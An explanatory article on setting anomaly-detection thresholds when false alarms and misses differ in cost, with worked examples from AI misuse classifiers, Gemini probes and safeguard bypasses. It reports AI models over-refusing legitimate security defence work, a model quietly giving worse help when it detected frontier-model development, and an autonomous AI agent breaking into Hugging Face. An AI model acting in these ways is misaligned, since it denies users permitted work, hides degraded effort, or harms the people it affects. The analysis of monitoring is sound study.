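# Choosing an anomaly-detection threshold when false alarms and missed detections have different costs

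## What a detection threshold decides

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for cases in a dataset that do not fit the usual pattern. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, network operators to catch intruders, hospitals to find disease in scans, and AI companies to find people who misuse their models. Most detectors give each case a number, called an anomaly score, that is higher for more suspicious cases. Someone then has to choose a threshold. A case that scores above it triggers an alarm, and everything else passes.

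An alarm might send a conversation to a human reviewer, block a card or suspend an account. A low threshold does this to many people who did nothing wrong, while a high one misses more harmful cases. Operators have to choose between these errors unless their detector separates harmful from harmless cases perfectly, and the choice is harder when one mistake is worse than the other, as is usually the case.

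### Scores, alarms and errors

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, it treats normal cases as following a probability distribution, and an anomaly is any case whose probability density under that distribution is at or below a cut-off. In most applications nobody knows the true distribution, so detectors approximate it. ContraLog, a detector for computer logs, for example, hides one log message at a time, predicts it from its neighbours, and raises the anomaly score when the real message differs from the prediction.

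Such a score measures how unusual a case is, and unusual cases are often harmless. Ruff and colleagues mention measurement errors, which are useless, and patients who survive cancer for a very long time, who may be the most informative people in the dataset. In company networks, harmless anomalies tend to come from ordinary work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of attack detection in system logs, deliberately adds legitimate activity that looks like an attack: nightly backups that read large amounts of data, launches of new services, and engineers using emergency access during an incident. False alarms are rarely random and concentrate on work like this.

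A false alarm, or type I error, is an alarm on a harmless case. A miss, or type II error, is a harmful case that triggers no alarm. Ruff and colleagues distinguish normal cases from anomalous ones, but people who act on alarms care about harm. An alarm on a harmless backup is therefore a false alarm, even if the backup is in fact unusual.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations with an AI model each day, of which 200 are misuse and 999,800 are harmless. The operators have one detector and four candidate thresholds, from A (the lowest) to D (the highest). The daily counts are rounded.

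| Threshold | False alarms | Detections | Misses | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 180 | 20 | 1% | 90% | 1.8% |
| B | 1,000 | 140 | 60 | 0.1% | 70% | 12.3% |
| C | 100 | 80 | 120 | 0.01% | 40% | 44% |
| D | 10 | 30 | 170 | 0.001% | 15% | 75% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm (10,000 out of 999,800 at threshold A). The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm (180 out of 200 at A). Together, these two rates are a threshold's operating point. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (180 out of 10,180 at A). The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which is 0.02% whichever threshold the operators pick.

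So far, the alarm unit has been the conversation. The operators could count messages, tasks or accounts instead, which would change the rates. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the corner where nothing triggers an alarm and ends at the corner where everything does. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right. Engineers use the curve to compare detectors, but *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that it does not single out a threshold, which the book calls "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". The curve also leaves out the base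 rate. On an ordinary ROC plot of the example, all four candidates would sit within the leftmost hundredth of the horizontal axis, and A, with 90% detection at 1% false alarms, would look excellent.

The table includes the number of harmful cases, which operators would rarely know. Examples of real harm are usually scarce when someone sets the threshold. Ruff and colleagues say that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and *GESR* (2026), a paper on detecting stealthy network communication, describes labelled attacks as "scarce, delayed, and often incomplete". Developers therefore tend to train the detector on normal data and set the threshold using a clean sample, a set of harmless cases kept aside for this purpose.

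A clean sample can be used to estimate the false-alarm rate quite well, but it contains no information about the detection rate. If the operators had 20 confirmed cases of misuse and threshold B caught 14 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. That range covers most of the gap between the detection rates at thresholds C and A. Future misuse may also look nothing like those 20 cases.

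### Why almost every alarm can be wrong

More than 98% of threshold A's alarms are false, even though its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is only 1%. It flags 9,998 of the 999,800 harmless conversations and 180 (90%) of the 200 harmful ones.

Bayes' theorem puts this in general form. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

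precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

When b is tiny, 1 − b is practically 1, so precision depends mostly on how f compares with b. For half of the alarms to be right, f must fall to about b times d. In the example, even a detector that misses nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% or lower. Improving the detection rate helps much less. If A caught all 200 cases of misuse, its precision would rise from 1.8% to 2.0%.

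Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for computer security. He assumed a small installation with a few tens of workstations, 1,000,000 audit records a day, and two intrusions a day that each leave traces in about ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are correct if detection is perfect, and about 58% are correct if the detection rate is 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct even if detection is perfect. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system, and he doubted that real systems could get it low enough while still catching half or more of the attacks. He admitted that his inputs were assumptions, since nobody had good figures on how often intrusions happened.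 But his conclusion holds even if those inputs are considerably wrong. With ten times as many intrusions, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still leave about five in six alarms wrong.

This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, a term from psychology, because people ignore the base rate when they judge by intuition. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

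Base rates this low do occur when monitoring AI systems. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, in addition to its figure of 0.01% for psychosis or mania. The worked example's 0.02% lies between these estimates, although they measure signs of distress rather than misuse, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially. OpenAI makes the same comparison with testing for rare diseases and accepts that a system that finds a useful share of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones.

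Published test results can hide the problem because researchers often test on data with a much higher share of anomalies than real traffic. *ContraLog* (Dietz, Klede and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the log detector, used test sets with equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences. On logs from HDFS, a distributed file system, it reports a precision of 93.9% and a detection rate of 74.6%, which together imply a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. The full HDFS dataset holds 558,223 normal sessions and 16,838 abnormal ones. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 32% on the full dataset and about 0.3% at the base rate of the worked example, only because anomalies are rarer.

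### What each extra detection costs

Precision describes all the alarms at one threshold. Someone choosing between two thresholds needs the exchange rate, which is the number of extra false alarms the lower threshold produces for each extra detection.

Going from D to C adds 90 false alarms and 50 detections, or 1.8 false alarms per extra detection. Going from C to B adds 900 false alarms and 60 detections, or 15 per extra detection. Going from B to A adds 9,000 false alarms and 40 detections, or 225 per extra detection.

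Each time the threshold is lowered, the additional detections bring more false alarms with them, because the easy cases are caught first. The most blatant misuse scores above nearly everything else, and D already catches it. The remaining misuse scores about the same as odd but harmless conversations, so a threshold low enough to catch it flags them too. Of the 9,040 alarms that A adds to B, 40 are correct, fewer than one in 200. A's overall average of about 56 false alarms per detection, which might seem tolerable if misuse is serious, understates this increase because B already makes most of A's 180 detections with far fewer false alarms.

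The exchange rate between false alarms and detections also depends on the base rate, which the ROC curve leaves out. Between B and A, the curve rises by 20 percentage points of detection for 0.9 points of false alarms, a slope of about 22.2. There are 4,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the step adds about 4,999 / 22.2 = 225 false alarms per extra detection. If misuse were a hundred times as common, with the detector and the curve unchanged, the same step would add only about 2.2.

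Choosing a threshold means deciding which of these trades to accept. An operator who chooses B accepts 15 false alarms for a detection but refuses 225. That makes sense if one miss does more damage than 15 false alarms and less than 225. The cost ratio is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm, and a short formula converts it into a threshold. Operators who never state a cost ratio still act on one, whatever their reasons, though a shortage of reviewers can force a higher threshold than the costs alone would justify.

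### The cost ratios inside default cut-offs

Many thresholds come from a convention or a software default. Choosing one of the common ones amounts to assuming a particular cost ratio, and for the example detector these ratios range from 1 to about 5,000.

The simplest default for detectors that output a probability of harm is to raise an alarm above 0.5. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, hard-codes this cut-off in its standard prediction function. Its guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, calls such rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". The guide's example is a tumour detector, where doctors would want an alarm at a much lower probability because missing a cancer is so much worse than doing another test. A case with a probability of exactly 0.5 is as likely to be harmless as harmful, so a threshold there accepts at most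 one extra false alarm for each extra detection, which implies a cost ratio of 1.

*Mathematics of Data Science* gives two conditions for using a threshold of 0.5: harmful and harmless cases are about equally common, and the two errors cost about the same. The first condition is unnecessary if the probabilities are accurate, because accurate probabilities already take the base rate into account. Accurate here means that, for example, about 30% of the cases given a 30% probability of being harmful turn out to be harmful. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that when the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold depends only on the costs.

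They also show that accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, builds in the same equal costs. In the worked example D makes 180 errors a day, C 220, B 1,060 and A 10,020. Switching the detector off would make 200. Judged by accuracy, then, D beats having no detector by a hair, and the other three are worse than nothing. Hardly anyone running a misuse monitor would agree, yet accuracy remains a standard yardstick. Flores and colleagues had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, in more than half of the relevant papers. (Those papers use accuracy to compare models, which is a milder fault than setting a live threshold by it.)

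For rare events, researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. F1 is twice the number of detections divided by the sum of twice the detections, the false alarms and the misses. The four candidates score 0.03, 0.21, 0.42 and 0.25, so this method selects C. *Mathematics of Data Science* calls this a pragmatic choice when the impact of each error is unknown. F1 has the advantage of ignoring the many harmless cases that raise no alarm, which make accuracy look so good.

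Maximising F1 also implies a cost ratio, but one that changes with the quality of the detector. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for accurate probabilities the best cut-off is half the best achievable F1. If C is the best of all possible thresholds in the example, the cut-off is a probability of 0.21. At that cut-off, each further detection brings about 3.75 false alarms, so the operators would be treating a miss as 3.75 times as bad as a false alarm. If they install a better detector whose best F1 is 0.8, the cut-off rises to 0.4 and the cost ratio drops to 1.5, although a missed case does as much harm as before. Lipton and colleagues also proved that with a useless detector that gives every conversation the same score, maximising F1 means flagging everything. At a base rate of 0.02%, this amounts to a cost ratio of 5,000.

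Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, compared the cheapest threshold with the best-F1 threshold on a public dataset of telephone customers, where the task is to predict who will cancel. He priced a retention offer at $50 and a lost customer at 24 months of bills. The cheapest threshold lay between 0.04 and 0.07, roughly a fifth to a tenth of the best-F1 threshold, and using it saved about $78,000 per 1,000 customers. That saving is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that every offer to a customer who was about to leave works. The finding that the best-F1 threshold is too high is easier to trust, because losing two years of bills costs many times more than $50 and F1 takes neither cost into account.

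The practice continues where the consequences of errors matter much more. At SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa, staff insert copper wires into the core by hand to measure the neutron flux, and a badly inserted wire gives a distorted profile. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for these profiles, tried thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the scores of normal profiles, and kept the one with the best F1. They note that undetected anomalies could ultimately affect reactor performance and core safety parameters. A false alarm presumably means that someone has to check a measurement again, but the rule for choosing the threshold doesn't account for this difference.

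A percentile can also serve as the whole rule. Dietz and colleagues set ContraLog's threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in a clean sample, and describe this as a "suitable naive heuristic" for their three datasets. The rule is practical because it needs no harmful examples, but it fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, regardless of the base rate or the cost of a false alarm. In the worked example, 5% means about 50,000 false alarms a day, which is 40,000 more than at A. Only 20 cases of misuse are missed at A, so each extra detection would add at least 2,000 false alarms.

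An automatic search for the threshold still makes an assumption about the relative costs of misses and false alarms. scikit-learn has a tool that tunes the threshold to maximise a metric, by default balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that pass. Weighting those two shares equally makes one harmful conversation count as much as 4,999 harmless ones, only because harmless conversations are 4,999 times as common. The tool selects A from the four candidates. If misuse doubled, the implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm would halve.

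## Putting a cost on each kind of error

A default cut-off carries a cost ratio that nobody chose. To choose one deliberately, operators have to estimate what a false alarm costs and what a miss costs. They can do this in four steps:

1. Name the action that an alarm triggers.
2. List everyone who loses something from a false alarm, and everyone who loses something from a miss.
3. Put figures on whatever can be counted, such as reviewers' wages, stolen money or hours of lost work.
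4. For the rest, ask the people responsible how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one miss.

Only the ratio affects the threshold, so the unit can be dollars, hours or anything else that suits both errors.

The first step is to specify what action an alarm triggers, because the other steps depend on it. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from B to A adds 225 false alarms for each extra detection. If each alarm sends a conversation to a reviewer at a cost of $10, reviewing those false alarms costs $2,250. If each alarm bans an account, 225 innocent people lose their accounts. An operator could reasonably lower the threshold in the first case but not the second, although the detector and the misuse are the same.

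### The action behind the alarm

| Action | What a false alarm costs | What a correct alarm prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Storage and some privacy | Nothing at the time, though it helps a later investigation |
| Human review | A few minutes of paid work, and a stranger reads the conversation | Further harm, if the reviewer acts in time |
| Switching to a weaker model | A worse answer | Harm that only the stronger model makes possible |
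| Blocking | No answer, and a delay | This attempt, until the user rephrases it or goes elsewhere |
| Banning | The account and any work that depends on it | Further attempts from that account |
| Telling the police | An investigation of an innocent person | Possibly harm well beyond the service |

The last column matters because a miss costs only the harm that the alarm would have prevented. If alarms go into a log that nobody opens for a month, missing a case costs little more than catching it.

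Human review is the easiest action to price. In *Towards Cost-Balanced Intrusion Detection in OT Environments*, Morin and Moore priced it for operational technology (OT), the computer systems that run industrial equipment. They divided an industry figure of 1,700 alerts reviewed per day among 25 analysts working eight hours each, which gives 8.5 alerts per analyst per hour, or about seven minutes per alert. Based on official salary data plus 50% for benefits, each review costs $9.89. At that price, false alarms would cost about $9,900 a day at threshold B and about $99,000 a day at threshold A.

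In medicine, as with the tumour detector, an alarm often leads only to another test. Ruff and colleagues therefore aim for a miss rate close to zero in a detector for thyroid disease and accept the extra false alarms. Their argument would be weaker if the follow-up test were dangerous.

Anthropic, an AI company, also chose a fairly mild response to alarms for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026 as its most capable public model. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that act as detectors, check each request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier raises an alarm, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes this as "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

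A false alarm therefore only switches most users from one strong model to another, which makes a low threshold easier to justify. Anthropic set a cautious threshold and admitted that it would flag harmless requests. False alarms may be worse for some developers. Anthropic tells customers who reach the model through their own software to configure the fallback themselves, so if they haven't, their program presumably just gets a refusal.

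The launch post gives no false-alarm rate, but it says the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct alarms and is measured per session, which may contain many requests. Since it also includes every false alarm, at most about 5% of harmless sessions triggered one. If the true figure was close to 5% and misuse was as rare as in the worked example, more than 99% of the fallbacks happened in harmless sessions.

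A false alarm does more harm when the user doesn't know about it. Silicon Canals, a news site, reported that Fable 5 at launch gave worse help without any notice when it detected work on building frontier language models. A user flagged by mistake wouldn't know to rephrase the request or switch to another tool, and might rely on the bad answer. Anthropic now says that its checks on Fable models are meant to fall back visibly, although it blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

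Banning is harsher, and it is hard to tell from the published figures how often accounts are banned by mistake. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The overturned bans were about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of all bans. The share of bans that were mistakes is probably higher than 0.1%, because there was only one appeal for every 28 bans, and innocent people may have opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless accounts.

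In the same six months, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house that passes reports of child sexual exploitation to the police. A mistaken report could put an innocent person under investigation, and a successful appeal to Anthropic would not undo that.

Since the actions differ so much in cost, an operator can attach several of them to one score, each with its own threshold. Biao (2025), in *SecureBank*, a design for bank security, proposes letting a payment through at low risk, asking the customer for more proof of identity at medium risk, and blocking it at high risk. Asking an honest customer for a code is a small cost, so that threshold can be much lower than the one for blocking. (Biao's experiment tested only a single threshold.)

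### People who pay without choosing

The company that sets a threshold pays its reviewers and loses some annoyed customers, but most of the harm from false alarms falls on innocent users, and most of the harm from misses falls on the victims of misuse. A company that counts only its own losses can therefore set the threshold too low, if it expects public blame for misuse but rarely hears from frustrated users, or too high, if it notices every lost customer but has no connection to the victims.

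In July 2026, other companies' false alarms hindered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as it responded to a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own machines. Each false alarm left the provider with just one unanswered request, while Hugging Face lost a tool in the middle of an attack.

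In *The safety penalty*, a commentary for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response and that most organisations could not have made it. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, and it adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Bianco's more convincing point is that attackers can pick a model that never refuses them, so this kind of false alarm mostly harms defenders.

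False alarms can be more common where they are more costly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending computer systems in a competition. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false alarm. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. The false alarms were concentrated in work where help mattered most, so assigning each one the cost of an average unanswered question would underestimate their total cost.

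Users could not easily fix the problem by explaining themselves, either. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being authorised, against 11.6% of those that did not, and the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed those statements from the same requests. These rates are only of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 and the refusals came from their training rather than from a separate detector with a threshold.

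The operator's count of false positives leaves out some losses to harmless users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as an alarm on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and that scope includes virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a vaccine researcher's question sets off the alarm and goes to the weaker model, it therefore doesn't count as a false positive, even though she is harmless and gets a worse answer. Anthropic acknowledges this loss and says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

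Anthropic explained how it weighed the two errors. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" and because the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. A delayed launch is neither a miss nor a false alarm, but its cost belongs in the calculation too. For the first two months, the early launch meant false alarms for people with ordinary health questions. In August, a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, so most of the alarms it removed were probably false.

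### Estimates in money

In Morin and Moore's estimates, the cost of a false alarm is fixed at $9.89, but the cost of a miss varies widely, and so does the ratio between them. For an electricity company, they assumed that a missed attack causes a momentary power cut, and multiplied the number of households by a survey-based cost of $3.90 each. The loss is about $30,000 in Claremore, a small town in Oklahoma, and $2.2 million in Dallas, which gives cost ratios of about 3,000 and 226,000. For industrial 3D printers, where a missed attack ruins an hour's worth of titanium, the ratio ranges from about 21 for the slowest printer to 1,400 for the fastest.

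These differences change what the company should do. Morin and Moore found that, with 2,000 alerts a day and a 10% chance of an attack per year, the cheapest policy for Claremore was to review no alerts and accept the occasional power cut. In Dallas, with the same detector and odds, reviewing some alerts was worth the money.

The outage figures cover households' losses but not the electricity company's, so a company looking only at its own accounts would get a different figure. They also omit shops and factories, for which Morin and Moore could not get local numbers. Howe, Morin and colleagues note in *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments* that business customers bear most of the losses in a power cut, so the true cost of a miss is probably several times higher.

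Howe and colleagues started from the same estimates. Because most missed attacks do no damage, they assumed a 1% chance that a miss leads to a loss, which reduced the average outage cost of about $1,000,000 to $10,000 per miss. They then divided by four because there were four types of attack, which gave $2,500. Adjusting for the chance of a loss is sensible, although the 1% is a guess. Dividing by four is hard to defend, because the existence of three other types doesn't reduce the damage from an attack that gets through.

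They also tried other assumptions about damage, attack types and analysts' pay. For the electricity network, the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm ranged from about 2 ($110 to $50) to 25,000 ($250,000 to $10). Taking costs into account saved 59% on average compared with a detector built for accuracy. That saving is calculated from the same assumed costs, so it shows that the method works as designed but is weak evidence of what a real company would save.

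Other researchers assume a cost ratio. Biao tested a fraud detector on 284,807 card payments, counting a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. On the test data, the resulting threshold caught 76 of 99 frauds and produced 31 false alarms. Biao calls the ratio an experimental assumption and tells banks to substitute their own figure.

Many security teams seem to have no cost figure. Morin and Moore write that analysts "almost never explicitly account for costs" and instead use a fixed cut-off such as 50%, or adjust the detector until staff can keep up with the alerts. They cite no survey for this, but it matches the reliance on conventions and software defaults in other fields. This is a pity, because a security team knows its own wages and past losses far better than an academic does. Even an assumed cost figure, such as 50, would be better in one respect, because a colleague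 can see it and object.

### Why one figure per error can mislead

All these estimates assign a single cost to all misses and a single cost to all false alarms, though real cases vary. The card data that Biao used include the amount of each payment, so a missed fraud of €5 could count for less than one of €2,000, but the flat 50 applies to both.

The spread is wider for AI misuse. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It wants its classifiers to block everything in the worst category, which includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. It also blocks the second category, which covers work that both professionals and attackers do, such as developing exploits, until it can check who is asking. It allows many requests in the third, such as scanning public systems, and intends to allow everything in the fourth, such as debugging.

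Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) runs from level 0 to level 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a level 4 case is 125 times as bad as a level 1 case. An average cost over such a range depends almost entirely on how many of the worst cases it includes, and those cases have the least data. Estimating a separate cost for each category avoids this problem, and if the detector can tell the categories apart, each can have its own threshold.

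A miss also has a lower expected cost when another defence might stop the harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several defences besides the classifiers, including training the model to decline dangerous requests and reviewing past use for suspicious patterns. If the other defences stop nine out of ten harmful requests that get past the detector, the expected cost of a miss is a tenth of what it would be without them. Operators should estimate that share from requests the detector missed, because wording that gets past one defence may well get past the others.

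The choice of unit can also distort the estimated cost of a miss. Howe and colleagues charge $2,500 for each missed network packet, but an attack usually consists of many packets, and catching one may be enough to stop it. Their data contain 1,199 packets from an attack that uploads a malicious program. If the detector missed all of them, the total cost would be about $3 million, three times the estimated cost of the power cut. If it caught just one, the total would be almost the same, although an analyst would have been alerted. The cost of a miss has to apply to the same unit that the detector counts as a case, and here it would have been safer to assign a cost to each attack rather than each packet.

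Sometimes a single miss causes the whole loss. A thief who copies a company's customer database once has no need to do it again. Kontorovich, Hendler and Menahem (2011), in *Metric anomaly detection via asymmetric risk minimization*, proposed a risk model for this situation. Each false alarm costs one unit, and there is one large cost, K, if the detector misses one or more anomalies. Missing ten costs no more than missing one. The expected cost is therefore

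number of false alarms + K × probability of at least one miss.

Suppose that five of the day's conversations in the worked example are attempts at something catastrophic, and that the detector catches each one independently at the rates in the table. If the detection rate is d, the chance of at least one miss, and so of disaster, is 1 − d⁵. That is 99% at threshold C, 83% at B and 41% at A. Going from C to B lowers the chance by 16 percentage points, and going from B to A lowers it by 42, although the second step adds fewer detections. The last few detections are worth the most here because catching four of the five attempts still doesn't prevent disaster. If each miss had its own separate cost, they would be worth no more than the first few.

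Under the same model, a more sensitive threshold is sometimes not worth its extra false alarms. If all 200 harmful conversations were attempts of this kind, even threshold A would almost certainly miss at least one, since its chance of catching them all is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than one in a billion. None of the four thresholds would noticeably reduce the risk, so the best choice would be D, which raises only ten false alarms. Operators in that position need a better detector or a second defence.

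Fable 5 came close to this kind of all-or-nothing loss. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had given attackers almost nothing. The miss did little harm by that measure, but it cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales and left its customers without the model for as long. It also led the company to accept more false alarms on ordinary coding.

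### The weights behind Google's misuse detector

When nobody can estimate what the errors cost in money, the people responsible can directly state how many false alarms they consider as bad as one missed detection. Google DeepMind did something close to this for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when people ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small model that computes a score from the numbers a language model produces internally while processing a prompt. This takes much less computation than having a second language model read every prompt. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

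The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about security. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and because they almost never want to flag an ordinary user but accept occasionally flagging a harmless security question.

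These weights look as if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss. But they apply to rates, so, as with balanced accuracy, each harmful case counts for more because there are so few. In the worked example, one more false alarm adds 50/999,800, or 0.00005, to the weighted sum, and one more miss adds 5/200, or 0.025. A single miss therefore counts about 500 times as much as a single false alarm. In general,

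cost ratio = (weight on misses / weight on false alarms) × harmless cases per harmful case.

In the example this is 0.1 × 4,999, or about 500.

The researchers had started with a weight of 1 on misses, which at this base rate implies a ratio of about 100. They changed it to 5 after seeing what they call "extremely high" miss rates. Their results for the probe design they selected show the effect:

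| Test prompts | Error | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | False alarms | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, very long | False alarms | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 1.64% | 11.48% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 9.96% | 3.03% |
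| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Misses | 7.67% | 2.41% |
| Attacks that an AI rewrote as stories | Misses | 69.61% | 42.46% |

With the worked example's traffic, the rates for short prompts mean about 4,900 more false alarms a day and 16 more detections, or roughly 300 false alarms per extra detection. Someone with a cost ratio of 100 should refuse that trade and someone with a ratio of 500 should accept it, which is what the two sets of weights did. (Part of the difference may come from the probe itself, because the researchers trained 100 copies and used the weights to pick the best copy as well as the threshold.)

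Changing the weights after seeing the results is a reasonable way to find out what one wants, though it could look like cheating. Few people can say in advance whether a miss is worth 100 false alarms or 500. It is easier to look at a detector that misses one short attack in six and decide that this is too many. The researchers also published both sets of results, and the change did not favor their probe. With the old weights, the selected probe had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models that they had prompted to act as detectors. With the new weights, both models did better than the probe alone, although the probe paired with Flash did better than either. The cost ratio therefore affects which detector looks best, as well as where to set its threshold.

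The weight of 2 on harmless security questions did not affect the threshold, because the data used to choose the threshold contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The security questions appeared only later, in the test. Much of the burden of the revision still fell on security professionals. The probe now flags about one in 15 of their harmless questions, up from one in 50, and Campbell and colleagues found that AI models already refused these users too often.

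Even if the weight had affected the result, it would not necessarily have made these false alarms count for less. Suppose that 1% of the harmless conversations in the worked example, about 10,000 a day, are about security. One false alarm among them would add 2/10,000 to the weighted sum, while one among the other 990,000 would add 50/990,000. A false alarm for a security professional would therefore count about four times as much as one for an ordinary user, despite its lower weight.

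Kramár and colleagues mention "a misuse mitigation" but don't specify what happens to a prompt that the probe flags. A ratio of 500 may be too low if the prompt only goes to a reviewer, at a cost of ten dollars, and far too high if the user loses an account.

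## Computing the threshold from the costs

Once operators have put a cost on each kind of error, they can find the best threshold by adding up the total cost at every candidate threshold and picking the one with the lowest total. Alternatively, they can calculate a cut-off from the two costs and compare each case with it.

### Adding up the cost of each threshold

Write M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm, with b, d and f as before for the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A case is harmful with probability b, and the detector misses a share 1 − d of harmful cases. A case is harmless with probability 1 − b, and a share f of harmless cases trigger an alarm. The expected cost per case is therefore

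b·(1 − d)·M + (1 − b)·f·F.

Suppose the operators in the worked example decide that one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If the unit of cost is one false alarm, F is 1 and M is 100. Threshold B then costs 0.0002 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.9998 × 0.001 × 1, or about 0.007 units per conversation, which comes to 7,000 units a day.

| Choice | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
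| A | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| C | 100 | 12,000 | 12,100 |
| D | 10 | 17,000 | 17,010 |
| No detector | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Flag everything | 999,800 | 0 | 999,800 |

B has the lowest cost, which agrees with the exchange rates. When a detection is worth 100 false alarms, moving from C to B is worthwhile because it adds only 15 false alarms per extra detection, while moving from B to A adds 225. A threshold between the four candidates might have an even lower cost. The ideal threshold is the one at which the next detection would add exactly 100 false alarms.

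### The probability cut-off

The second method looks at one case at a time. If a case has probability p of being harmful, letting it pass has an expected cost of p·M, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F. The alarm is cheaper when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, which happens when p is above

F / (F + M).

At a cost ratio of 100, the cut-off is 1/101, or just under 1%. An alarm can therefore be the right decision for a conversation that is almost certainly harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The 1% applies only to the least suspicious flagged conversation. Most flagged conversations are more likely to be harmful, so 12.3% of B's alarms are correct.

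So far, correct decisions have cost nothing. Elkan's general rule drops that assumption. Let T be the cost of a correct alarm and N the cost of correctly letting a harmless case pass. The cut-off becomes

(F − N) / ((F − N) + (M − T)).

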